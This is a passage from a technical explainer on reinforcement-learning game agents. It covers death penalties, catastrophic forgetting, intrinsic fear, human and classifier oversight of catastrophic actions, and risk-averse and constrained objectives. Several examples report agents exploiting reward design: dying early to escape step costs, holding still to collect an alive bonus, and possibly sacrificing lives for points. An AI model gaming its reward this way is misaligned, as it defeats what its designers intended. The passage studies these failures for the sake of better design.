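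### Penalties that make an early death worthwhile

A small penalty for every step, meant to stop the agent from wasting time, can make dying worthwhile. A penalty for dying prevents this only if it is large enough. With a step penalty of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that lives forever without scoring receives a total discounted penalty of 0.1 + 0.099 + 0.09801 + … = 10. If the penalty for dying is only 5, that agent would do better to die immediately.

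The shaping theorem gives the same figure. A constant potential of 10 for every living state adds 0.99 × 10 − 10, or −0.1, to the reward on each ordinary step. The theorem requires the potential to be zero when the episode ends, so the final step adds −10. Penalties of 0.1 on each ordinary step and 10 on the final step therefore leave the original best policy unchanged. If the penalty for dying is smaller than 10, the step penalty pushes the agent towards death, and only the part above 10 discourages dying.

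Whether the agent seeks death depends on how well it plays. In the invented level, a competent agent collects 0.1 points a step, which cancels the 0.1 deducted for each step, so any penalty for dying gives it a reason to stay alive. A beginner that finds half as many jewels loses a net 0.05 a step, or 5 in total over an endless life, so it would lose less by dying if the penalty were 4. Raising γ to 0.999 gives distant losses more weight, so an endless life without points loses 100 in total instead of 10.

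*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes the problem in simulated bodies, where training usually ends an episode as soon as the body loses its balance. The paper suggests either a penalty for ending early or an "alive bonus", a small reward for every step before the episode ends.

In the PlayStation game Kula World, the player guides a ball across a platform, collecting objects and keys before reaching a goal square. *The PlayStation Reinforcement Learning Environment (PSXLE)* (Purves, Cangea and Veličković, 2019) defines a reward for the game that includes a penalty for losing. The agent receives 0.2 for a coin, 0.4 for a key, 0.6 for a piece of fruit, 1 for completing the level and −1 for losing, whether it falls off, hits a spike or runs out of time. Every action also carries a small constant penalty, whose size is set separately.

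In one level, the ball has to jump between islands, and a jump can either open the way to more coins or end the game. Suppose the agent has a return of 1 still to come and considers a risky jump for a coin. With γ = 0.99, the penalty of 1 lowers the highest risk of dying it will accept from about 17% to about 9%. The agent would still risk the whole level for one coin about as readily as the clipped agent in the earlier example.

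The action cost matters most for an agent that can't yet collect anything or finish the level. It will lose when the clock runs out, so it can only choose when to lose. Discounting makes a later penalty count for less, but each extra move adds an action cost. With γ = 0.99, the two effects balance at a cost of 0.01 per action, whatever the time limit. Above that, the agent does best to roll off the edge immediately. Without discounting, the same is true for any action cost. A designer could avoid this by penalizing a fall more than running out of time, which the software allows.

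An alive bonus avoids the need for a separate death penalty. In an endless task with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 a step gives the same incentive to survive as a death penalty of 10. But the agent also loses the bonus when it finishes a level, so it may put off winning. A few of the Riverraid agents described earlier exploited a reward of this kind by holding their plane still.

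## Why penalised agents keep dying, and learned danger signals

An agent receives a death penalty only when it dies. Once it has learned to avoid a danger, the penalty stops appearing in its training data, and its network can gradually lose what it learned. This loss, called catastrophic forgetting, can cause the agent to repeat a fatal mistake even when the reward function penalises it heavily.

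### How a network forgets a danger

An agent that uses a neural network can forget that a move is fatal, because all its value estimates depend on the same weights. Each correction for one situation slightly changes the estimates for others. The agent usually meets those other situations again and corrects the errors. But it no longer meets a danger that it avoids, so the estimate there can drift until the fatal move has the highest value. The agent then tries the move, dies, and has to learn to avoid it again. This would not happen if the agent kept its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each state, because changing one entry would leave the others alone.

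DQN delays this by training on a buffer of stored steps. Saunders and colleagues used a buffer of a million steps, or about 18.5 hours of play at 15 decisions a second. If the agent avoids a danger for longer than that, the buffer no longer contains any example of it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that storing every step wouldn't solve the problem, because deaths would become a tiny share of the data. A larger penalty doesn't help either if the agent never trains on a step that contains it.

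In most arcade games, nearly every episode ends with the character's death, so deaths remain in the data. But the agent can forget a particular danger, such as one on an early level that it now passes easily. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) found that learning one segment of a game often increased prediction errors in other segments. Scores levelled off because the network couldn't train on later segments without getting worse at earlier ones. When they artificially controlled for this interference, scores rose. Their evidence concerns scores, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how many deaths interference causes.

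### A penalty that no score could repay

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a very large penalty would eventually stop an agent from making a particular mistake, which they called a catastrophe. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on Level 1. The penalty was larger than their agents' best return, by 46 in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner. Later points therefore could not make up for a catastrophe, so the agents had no incentive for the deliberate deaths described earlier.

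The paper is mainly about having a person, and later a classifier trained on that person's decisions, block dangerous actions. In the comparison method, a person blocked the agent's catastrophic actions at the start of training, and after that the agent received only the penalty. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to reach zero. In Road Runner, it sometimes got stuck in a policy of dying quickly, and so received one huge penalty after another.

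Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations for the results in Pong. The agent might have caused catastrophes by chance, because it used A3C, an algorithm that learns a probability for each action and then chooses at random according to those probabilities. Alternatively, it might have forgotten the danger. They tested these explanations on the agent whose catastrophic actions the classifier blocked, counting how often it attempted one. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it chose at random or always took the most probable action. The table gives attempts per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

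| | Random choice | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Learning off | 0.003 (0.001) | 0 (0) |

The agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 83 episodes with normal training. Switching off learning cut the rate by three quarters, and switching off both learning and random choices cut it to zero. Removing the random choices while the agent kept learning raised the rate more than sixfold, so random choices can't be the main cause. The network's probabilities also suggest that it forgets. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

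The rate of 0.079 may be high because an agent that always takes the most probable action is not penalised for the bad action until that action has become its first choice. An agent that chooses at random will occasionally try the bad action while its probability is still low, and the penalty then pushes the probability back down.

A designer could stop training once the agent plays well, but would have to choose the moment carefully. A network frozen when the bad action has a probability of 0.3 would be dangerous. The test also covers only one artificial danger in one game. In Road Runner, some deaths may have had other causes, because a small enough risk of dying is worth taking for points even when the penalty is very large.

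### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues proposed giving the agent a second network that remembers what danger looks like. They call the method intrinsic fear and the second network the fear model. It works as follows:

1. When the character dies, the agent puts the last k states before the death into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer.
2. The fear model trains on batches drawn half from each buffer. It learns to output a number F(s) close to 1 for states that resemble those in the danger buffer and close to 0 for the others.
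3. The agent's main network trains on its usual target minus the fear model's output, multiplied by a constant λ.

With s′ as the next state and a′ as an action available there, the new target is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward just received and max Q(s′, a′) is the best value estimate for the next state. If the character dies on this step, the target is r − λ.

The danger buffer never discards a state, which is practical as long as deaths are rare. Half of every batch still comes from old deaths long after the agent has stopped dying, so the fear model keeps its estimates even if the main network's estimates drift. Lipton and colleagues also raised λ gradually from zero because this made training more stable.

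They describe F as the probability of dying within k steps, but the even split between the buffers inflates it. Suppose only 1% of the states an agent visits lead to death within k steps. A state that is equally common in both buffers, relative to their size, then has a real risk of 1%, but the fear model should learn to output 0.5. F is therefore better read as a warning level than as a probability.

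The agent also loses points for near misses. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the agent in the invented level spends three steps beside a monster with F at 0.9. It loses 1.35 points even if it then kills the monster safely, so it gains only 3.65 points overall from the 5-point prize. Under potential-based shaping, the agent would get those 1.35 points back when it left the dangerous position. Under intrinsic fear it doesn't, so intrinsic fear can change which policy is best.

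The number k, which the paper calls the fear radius, determines how early the warning comes. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, Lipton and colleagues began with a small k. Some runs survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model warned only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave outputs between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could distinguish mild from serious danger. Lipton and colleagues then raised k to 20 for this task. If k is too large, the danger buffer fills with states that were safe when the agent passed through them.

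### When the best policy stays the same

Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the agent can lose through intrinsic fear. They assumed that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear model is accurate, and that the best policy for the original reward spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. The best policy with intrinsic fear then earns at most λε less per step, on average, than that policy. If some best policy for the original reward never enters a danger state, ε is zero and the agent loses no reward.

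This guarantee weakens as λ grows. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the agent loses at most 0.005 per step. With λ at 40, which the paper used for one of its toy tasks, the limit is 0.4 per step, or 40% of the highest possible reward. A second theorem shows that the loss caused by errors in the fear model shrinks as the model gets more training examples.

The theorem's important assumption is that the best policy stays away from danger. This is reasonable for Cart-Pole, where the agent gains nothing by letting the pole tilt. It fails in GoldDigger, where the character has to stand next to a monster to kill it, so the agent must enter danger states to earn those points. Intrinsic fear may well make the agent leave some monsters alone. A designer who thinks dying loses the agent too few points would welcome that, but the theorem then offers little assurance, because its guarantee for the original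 best policy applies only where the score already favours avoiding danger and the agent has trouble learning or remembering to do so.

### Results in toy tasks and Atari games

Lipton and colleagues designed the game Adventure Seeker to expose forgetting. The player stands on a hill and moves left or right in small steps, with some random noise. The reward at each step equals the player's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, but stepping past either end is fatal. A good player climbs to a safe height and turns back whenever it gets too close to the edge. DQN quickly learned to do this, but with further training it switched to always moving right and died.

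With intrinsic fear (k = 5, λ = 40), every agent stopped dying within 14 runs of the game. In Cart-Pole, ordinary DQN settled into a constant rate of failures, and agents with intrinsic fear did far better. Lipton and colleagues also tried training DQN more often on the stored catastrophes, without a fear model, but this didn't improve on ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent needs to learn about the states that lead up to a death as well as the death itself.

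They then tested three Atari games with k at 5 and λ at 0.5, counting every lost life as a catastrophe.

- In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must not hit them, agents with intrinsic fear scored more and died less.
- In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agents with intrinsic fear learned to cross.
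- In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and has to surface for air, agents with intrinsic fear scored clearly more but died about as often as the others.

The Freeway result probably has little to do with forgetting, since the fear model supplied a signal about traffic where the game supplied none.

Seaquest shows why a higher score doesn't prove that an agent is safer. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to score more by sacrificing lives. The small λ makes this plausible. Even if the fear model output its maximum value on all five steps before a death, the penalty would total only about 3 points, in addition to the future rewards the agent lost by dying. If the rewards were clipped, as was usual with DQN, three fish would offset that penalty. The fear model may have helped the agent learn the game faster without penalising death enough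 for the agent to avoid it.

### Later danger signals

More recent studies have tried related signals, though none of those described here repeats the Atari experiments. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent to recognise danger without having to die first. They trained a memory network on 38 short examples of walking towards a fatal spot, then penalised a PPO agent whenever its recent steps looked similar to those examples. The agent had to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal without stepping into the road.

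Episodes could last up to 150 steps. Ordinary PPO averaged 115 steps. Agents with the new signal averaged 129 or 135 when a fairly loose match triggered the penalty, but 108 when only a very close match did. The gains are modest given only five runs per method, and almost no agent reached the goal, so these agents mostly learned to stay alive without learning the task.

An older version of the signal, which compared single images, did much worse, averaging 61 steps. Sanchez and colleagues explain that this version slightly penalized every step, which made an early death worthwhile, like the step penalties described earlier. Intrinsic fear has the same weakness if the fear model's output never quite reaches zero. In Adventure Seeker, where λ is 40, a false alarm of 0.04 in every state would deduct 1.6 points per step from a reward of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, an endless life would then be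 worth at most −60, which is worse than the roughly −40 from dying immediately.

Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, compared real mice with TD-MPC2, an agent that plans ahead using a learned model of its surroundings. Both had to cross an arena while a robot tried to catch them. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being caught. It succeeded about 80% of the time, close to the mice's 86%, but it took short routes near the robot, whereas the mice waited and kept to the walls.

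Han and colleagues made the agent more cautious with two changes. They multiplied the penalty in stored bad experiences by 200, and they subtracted a second danger signal from the learning target. This signal was based on how much the agent's value estimates differed between possible actions, which rose sharply when the robot appeared. After these changes, the average run lengthened from 7 steps to 14, the same as for mice, and the agent paused near the entrance in 32% of runs, up from none.

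Multiplying the penalty by 200 changes the reward as well as the memory, so the experiment doesn't show that the original agent had forgotten anything. The risk of a penalty of 1 may have been too small to outweigh the benefit of a shorter route. Han and colleagues also found that training worked best when bad experiences made up half of each batch, whereas Lipton and colleagues found no benefit from replaying catastrophes more often. But that comparison lasted only 5,000 steps, which is too short to reveal slow forgetting.

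A designer can give the agent a danger signal as an extra input instead of subtracting it from the reward. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a network to predict how many steps away the next failure was, and added its predictions to what the agent observed. The reward stays the same, so a false alarm does not directly reduce it.

A first experiment, on a small island where stepping into the water is fatal, showed why this might help. An ordinary DQN agent received penalties early on, came to rate every position as bad, and ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares. An agent that also received its distance from the water learned to reach the goal. In a harder task, where a simulated hand has to turn a pen without dropping it, the predictions cut drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797 for one algorithm and raised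 its average return from 4,154 to 7,176.

This method protects less against forgetting than intrinsic fear does. For algorithms that learn only from current play, Mani and colleagues discard experience from older policies, so examples of a danger the agent has long avoided can still disappear. But they found that predictions trained on a range of past policies worked better than those trained on the current policy alone.

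*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still subtracts fear from the target. It defines fear as a weighted sum of the predicted chance of a safety violation and the uncertainty of that prediction. Including uncertainty should make the agent wary of unfamiliar places, even if it has never crashed there. However, the paper measures uncertainty by averaging the spread that each of several models predicts, not by how much the models disagree, so the uncertainty would stay low if all the models were confidently wrong. The system reduced safety violations in simulated and real tests, but it also hands control to an expert when fear is high and learns from what the expert does, so the overall results can't show how much the fear term contributed.

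### Whether newer algorithms still forget

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, found forgetting in every kind of deep learning they tested, including reinforcement learning. They also cite earlier work showing that a few updates can change which action a value-based agent such as DQN prefers in a large share of situations. An agent's score may not reveal forgetting, because the agent can lose knowledge it doesn't currently need.

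How much a model forgets depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that language models and a simulated robot forgot less of their earlier tasks after reinforcement learning than after training on example answers, because reinforcement learning changed their behaviour less. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a common safeguard, penalizing a model for moving away from its old behaviour, usually checks this only on data from the current task, so it prevents forgetting only if the new data resemble the old. That condition isn't met for an agent that has learned to avoid a monster, because its new data no longer include the monster.

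*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested algorithms on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which had to keep below a speed limit. The robots lost legs and got them back every million steps. Forgetting is the drop in reward when an earlier condition returned, as a share of the reward gained in training. The safety cost rises the more a robot breaks the speed limit. CPO and PPO-Lag are designed to keep the average cost under a limit. Safe EWC subtracts the cost from the reward and resists changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier conditions.

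| Algorithm | Forgetting, HalfCheetah | Forgetting, Ant | Safety cost, HalfCheetah | Safety cost, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.242 | 0.022 | 7,368 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 0.588 | 0.303 | 496 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.284 | 0.001 | 831 | 1,010 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 0.051 | 393 | 312 |

CPO kept the cost low but forgot the most on both robots. PPO-Lag forgot a lot on one robot and almost nothing on the other, so a result from a single environment is weak evidence of how an algorithm performs in general. Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both, although PPO and PPO-Lag forgot less on Ant.

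These figures measure how well the robots remembered running, not the speed limit. Coursey and colleagues note that a poor runner seldom breaks the limit, so a robot that forgets how to run may become safer. In a game with monsters, though, an agent that forgets how to play is more likely to die.

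## Training agents to avoid low scores as well as seek high ones

A designer can change the numbers an agent learns from by adding a death penalty or a danger signal. Another option is to leave the score reward alone and change the objective, so that training no longer depends only on a policy's average return. A risk-averse objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It would suit someone like Zijlstra, the Diplomacy player who would accept a lower average for more consistent results. It's less clear that it would keep a game character alive, because a low score and a death are different events.

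### Ways to measure risk

Suppose a safe policy always scores 60 points, while a risky one scores 150 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. The risky policy has the higher average, 0.6 × 150 − 0.4 × 5 = 88, so ordinary training favours it. The table gives each policy's value under this average and under four risk-averse objectives. G is the return, E[ ] is an average, and Var(G) is the variance, the average squared distance of the return from its mean.

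| Objective | Formula | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | E[G] | 60 | 88 |
| Variance penalty, κ = 0.01 | E[G] − κVar(G) | 60 | 30 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.02 | −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)] | 60 | 38 |
| Worst case | lowest possible G | 60 | −5 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | average of the worst 25% of returns | 60 | −5 |

The variance of the risky policy is 0.6 × 0.4 × 155², or 5,766, so the safe policy has the higher value once κ exceeds about 0.005. But a variance penalty also penalizes unusually high scores. A policy that scores 60 or 300 with equal probability never does worse than the safe policy, but with κ = 0.01 its value is only 180 − 144 = 36.

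Exponential utility avoids this problem. Each extra point adds less utility than the one before, so a loss counts for more than an equal gain. The logarithm then converts the result back into points. The value is close to the average when β is close to zero and approaches the worst case as β grows. In the example, the safe policy is better once β exceeds about 0.01.

The worst-case objective ignores probability, so the risky policy would still be worth −5 if it failed once in a million games. When chance affects the game, nearly every policy has some disastrous outcome, so this objective is little help in choosing between them. Reward-robust training, which Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) study in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also uses a worst case, but over possible reward functions instead of unlucky games.

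Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, for a chosen α. With α = 1 it equals the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. The risky policy scores −5 in 40% of games, so its CVaR at α = 0.25 is −5. At α = 0.5, the worst outcomes also include some 150s, which raise the CVaR to 26. The safe policy has the higher CVaR for any α below about 0.69.

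Calculating CVaR takes some care when only a few scores are possible. The usual definition averages the returns below a cutoff, but no return in the example is below −5. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a formula that works in such cases:

CVaR = the highest value, over all targets ν, of ν − E[max(ν − G, 0)]/α

The average in this formula is the expected shortfall below the target. For the risky policy and the worst quarter of outcomes, a target of −5 gives −5, while a target of 0 gives 0 − (0.4 × 5)/0.25 = −8.

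CVaR also has a simple effect on the break-even death risk. Assume that the attack on the monster is the only uncertain event, and that its chance of killing the character, p, is below α. The worst fraction α then contains every fatal outcome and some successful ones, so attacking is better when

(α − p)(g + γV)/α > γV

and the break-even risk becomes

p* = αg / (g + γV)

This is the ordinary break-even risk multiplied by α. In the invented level with γ = 0.99, an agent that maximises its average return over the worst quarter accepts a risk of about 8% for the 5-point monster, instead of 34%.

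### Learning the spread of returns

DQN estimates only the average return of each action, which isn't enough to calculate any of these risk measures. Distributional reinforcement learning trains the network to estimate the whole distribution of each action's returns. The target is still the reward plus γ times a future return, but the future return comes from the estimated distribution for the next state.

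An early method, C51, assigns a probability to each return on a fixed list. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced IQN, a network that doesn't need the list. IQN takes the screen and a fraction q as inputs and estimates the matching quantile of the return distribution. For q = 0.1, this is the return that the agent will fall short of 10% of the time. When q = 0.1, training penalizes an estimate that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount.

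The ordinary version of IQN draws 32 random values of q between 0 and 1 for each action, averages the outputs, and takes the action with the highest average. A risk-averse version that maximises CVaR over the worst quarter draws q only between 0 and 0.25. For the risky policy in the example, an accurate network would output −5 for every q below 0.4, so the average would be −5, compared with 60 for the safe policy, and the agent would play safe.

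This works only if the network has learned about the bad outcomes. Dabney and colleagues distinguish chance in the game itself, which the distribution describes, from the agent's uncertainty about its own estimates, which the distribution leaves out. If the agent has never seen a certain monster kill its character, its estimates may contain no low returns for attacking that monster, and acting on the worst quarter won't make it more careful. The same problem can arise if the network has forgotten a danger.

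### What risk-averse agents have achieved

Dabney and colleagues tested risk-averse and risk-seeking versions of IQN on six Atari games (Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders) and judged every version by its ordinary average score. Two risk-averse versions clearly beat the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault. The more cautious of the two, which used the worst tenth of returns, did worse than the risk-neutral version on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking version did significantly worse on three of the six.

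An agent can raise its average score by no longer aiming for the highest average return. Dabney and colleagues leave the reason open but suggest that risk aversion may help the agent stay alive longer, which often brings more points. Discounting could explain why the agent needs this help. In the invented level with γ = 0.99, considering only the worst tenth of outcomes lowers the risk the agent accepts from 34% to 3.4%, which almost exactly corrects for the discounting. The experiment doesn't directly support either explanation, because Dabney and colleagues reported scores and not deaths.

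The paper's best-known result is a median score of 218% of human level across 57 Atari games, compared with 79% for DQN. Because the risk-neutral version achieved this score, the result shows that learning the distribution helps an agent play well but doesn't measure the value of caution.

In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) did measure failures. They argue that no single level of caution suits every situation, so their agent adjusts its caution at each step according to how unfamiliar its surroundings are. They train one network to imitate another on the states the agent visits, and use the imitation error as the measure of unfamiliarity, since it is larger in states unlike those. In simulated movement tasks, this method cut failure rates by up to a factor of seven compared with risk-neutral agents and agents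 with other risk settings. It also partly makes up for IQN's inability to recognize dangers it hasn't encountered.

Some newer tests use problems small enough that the right answer is known. *Value Flows* (2025) uses a machine-replacement problem with 11 states, in which never replacing the machine gives the best average return but risks a very bad result at the end. IQN and the paper's own method both found the best policy for the worst tenth of returns after about 600 training steps. C51 had not found it after 5,000, and ordinary Q-learning, the method behind DQN, learned never to replace the machine. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) applies this kind of test to planning programs and measures how close their plans come to the best possible CVaR as they run more simulations.

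Training an agent to avoid bad outcomes can considerably lower its average return, as an investment problem from Moghimi and colleagues shows. An investor starts with 100 and can buy one goal for 100 halfway through and another for 150 at the end. The early goal is worth 1,000 units of satisfaction and the late one 2,000. Over ten periods without discounting, a risk-neutral agent reached the late goal 77% of the time and averaged 1,782 units. An agent trained on the worst tenth of outcomes bought the early goal almost every time, reached the late one only 1% of the time, and averaged 1,007. The second agent's strategy is sensible for an investor who badly wants to avoid ending up with nothing, but it would be a poor choice for a player who wants a high average score.

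### Plans that stop looking best

A risk-averse agent may make a plan and then abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the agent has a 90% chance of receiving 2 points and finishing. Otherwise it must choose between 0 points for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 point and a 10% chance of −2.

Suppose the agent maximises CVaR over the worst tenth. At the start, the worst tenth consists of the games in which it has to make this choice. The gamble averages 0.7 in those games, so a plan to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7, while a plan to take the certain outcome has a CVaR of 0. But if the agent recalculates CVaR when it reaches the choice, the worst tenth of the gamble is −2, so it takes the certain 0. This is called time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best at the start is no longer best later.

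One remedy is to keep judging the plan from the start. The agent then has to change α as the game goes on. In the example, α rises from 0.1 to 1 when the agent reaches the choice, because every outcome from there was already in the original worst tenth. Another remedy is to calculate CVaR one step at a time, applying it to the CVaR of the next step. This is consistent but can make the agent extremely cautious. In a variant of the example, the agent accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a path with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5.

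Gagne and Dayan also compared the approaches on a grid above a pit of lava. The agent gains 3 points for leaving on the right, loses 2 for leaving on the left, and loses 15 if it falls into the lava. Every move can knock it down a row, and moving right is twice as likely to do so as moving left. With α = 0.18, the agent that calculates CVaR step by step heads left from the start. The agent that calculates CVaR afresh with the same α sets off to the right but turns back if it is knocked down. The agent that keeps its original objective continues right, even in the row just above the lava.

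This last agent would turn back if it started the game in that bottom row. It carries on because games that bring it near the lava are already among the worst 18%, and within those games it can only try for the best average. A consistent agent is therefore not necessarily a safe one, and a designer who wants the character to stay alive may prefer the inconsistent agent.

IQN uses the same fraction at every step, so it doesn't maximise the CVaR of the whole game's score, and its Atari results don't test that objective. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) discusses this problem in earlier methods and notes that a 2022 correction by Lim and Malik lacked a proof that learning converges. It offers an algorithm that has such a proof and also covers other risk measures.

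*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem by giving the agent a running total of its rewards, called stock. At each step, the latest reward is added to the total, and the result is divided by γ to allow for discounting. For CVaR, the total starts at minus the target ν, so it shows how far the agent still is from its target. In Gagne and Dayan's example, with a target of 1 and no discounting, the gamble falls short by 0.3 on average and the certain outcome by 1, so the agent gambles, as it planned. Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a single agent that could reach various chosen scores in the Atari game Pong. The experiment shows that running totals work with images from a real game, but it doesn't test whether they make an agent careful.

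### Why a new score reward is not enough

Rewriting the reward so that ordinary training produces a risk-averse agent, without a special algorithm, may require keeping track of the points collected so far. Suppose the aim is to maximise the average square root of the score. A 100-point jewel raises the square root by 10 at the start of the game, but by only about 1.6 when the agent already has 900 points. An ordinary reward depends only on the current situation and action, so it can't give the jewel both values unless the situation includes the points collected so far.

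*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves a general version of this when γ is at least 0.5. If a new reward ranks every possible course of play in the same order as the old one, the new return is the old return multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Neither change affects the agent's attitude to risk. This rules out exponential utility, square roots and other standard ways of making a gain count for less than an equal loss.

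The proof covers every conceivable sequence of situations, including ones that could never occur in the game. If each situation can arise in only one way, the situation determines how many points the agent has collected, and a suitable reward does exist. The designer would need detailed knowledge of the game to write that reward, and it wouldn't work for another game. The paper also shows that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, some reward makes that policy the best. But that reward may rank the other policies wrongly, which matters because training seldom finds the best one.

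Aversion to death is much easier to express. Dying is an event in the game, so an ordinary reward can penalize it regardless of the score.

### Discounting and risk together

Discounting can also make an agent's plans inconsistent. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how impatient the agent is. The agent may prefer $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, but also prefer $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365. An agent with a constant discount factor γ would have the same preference in both cases.

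In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi and colleagues propose handling both sources of inconsistency by giving the agent the time step as well as the running total, so it can keep pursuing the objective it had at the start. The method allows any discounting that never gives a later reward more weight than an earlier one, and works with variance penalties, exponential utility, CVaR and related measures. They prove that it finds the best policy when the game's length is fixed and known, and give approximations for longer tasks.

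A small grid problem in the paper shows why risk attitude and discounting need to be considered together. The agent chooses among six targets that differ in distance, average payoff and risk. Each combination of three risk attitudes and two kinds of discounting led to a different choice. Switching from a constant γ to hyperbolic discounting made the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target, but both risk-averse agents choose a more distant one.

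In the paper's Atari experiment, Moghimi and colleagues trained risk-neutral agents with hyperbolic discounting on 50 games, with three runs per game. The agent that discounted consistently beat an inconsistent one in 39 games, with an average improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%. Some of the gain came from knowing the time step. When the inconsistent agent also received it, the consistent one won in 33 games, with a median improvement of 8%. Moghimi and colleagues used clipped rewards in both training and the reported results, so these percentages don't measure gains in the actual game score. The experiment is good evidence for consistent discounting, but because the agents were risk-neutral, it doesn't test whether risk aversion improves scores or prevents deaths.

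Their theory also shows a problem with combining exponential utility and ordinary discounting. An agent that judges everything from the start of the game gives later rewards so little weight that it becomes nearly risk-neutral about them. Each step effectively multiplies β by γ. With γ = 0.99, β falls to a twentieth after 300 steps, or 20 seconds of an Atari game. So an agent that avoids a monster in the first few seconds may attack the same monster half a minute later.

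### When dying does not lower the score

Suppose one policy always scores 100 points and ends in the character's death, while another always scores 90 and keeps the character alive. Because neither score varies, a variance penalty has no effect, and the average, worst case, CVaR and exponential utility all rank the fatal policy higher. The same is true of any objective that depends only on the score and increases with it, however risk-averse it is.

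Jarne Ornia and colleagues treat the two concerns separately in their analysis of agents with limited budgets. For any two actions, they define a reward gap, the difference in average reward, and a survival gap, the difference in the chance of surviving the remaining rounds. For these two policies, the reward gap is 10 points in favour of the one that dies, and the survival gap is 100 percentage points in favour of the one that lives. A risk measure calculated from the score can't take the survival gap into account.

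Risk aversion helps when death cuts off points the agent would otherwise have earned, so its effect weakens as the game nears its end. With ten steps left in the invented level and no discounting, an agent that judges actions by the worst quarter of outcomes still accepts a 21% chance of dying for the 5-point monster. When no other points remain, it gains by attacking at any risk below 25% and is indifferent above that. Even an agent that considers only the worst case is indifferent when no other points remain, because dying leaves it with the same score as avoiding the monster.

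Points already collected can have the same effect. Moghimi and colleagues show that once an agent trained purely on CVaR has a high enough running total, what happens next may no longer affect its objective. If it has passed its target and can't lose points, even dying makes no difference. They recommend combining CVaR with some weight on the average return, which gives the agent an incentive to keep scoring. This also gives it an incentive to stay alive, but only to collect more points.

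Risk aversion would probably have different effects in the games described earlier. In GoldDigger, training on the worst quarter would focus on the PPO agent's very low scores, which could reduce deaths from attacks but not those caused by random moves. In CoastRunners, a risk-averse agent would have no reason to leave the lagoon and its steady supply of points. Risk aversion could even make matters worse in Road Runner, where dying sent the agent back to easier points.

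A risk-averse objective is more useful if dying lowers the return. In the invented level with γ = 0.99, a 1% risk limit requires a death penalty of about 485 points, but only about 110 if the agent maximises CVaR over the worst quarter of returns.

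## Setting a limit on the chance of dying

A risk measure calculated from the score can't distinguish a fatal game from a safe one that earned the same points. A designer can instead count deaths separately from points and limit how often the agent dies. The agent then aims for the highest score it can reach within that limit.

This approach is called constrained reinforcement learning. On every step, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward. The cost is 1 when the character dies and 0 otherwise. Writing J_r(π) for the average score of policy π and J_c(π) for its average total cost per game, the problem is to

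maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

If the character has one life, J_c is the probability of dying during a game, so d = 0.05 allows deaths in 5% of games. If it has several lives, J_c is the average number of deaths per game.

Both readings assume that the cost is not discounted. The standard formulation, as in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), discounts it along with the reward. With γ = 0.99, a death 300 steps (20 seconds) into the game has a cost of only 0.049, so a character that died at that point in every game would stay within a 5% limit.

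### A penalty that training adjusts

The usual method combines the score and the limit in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

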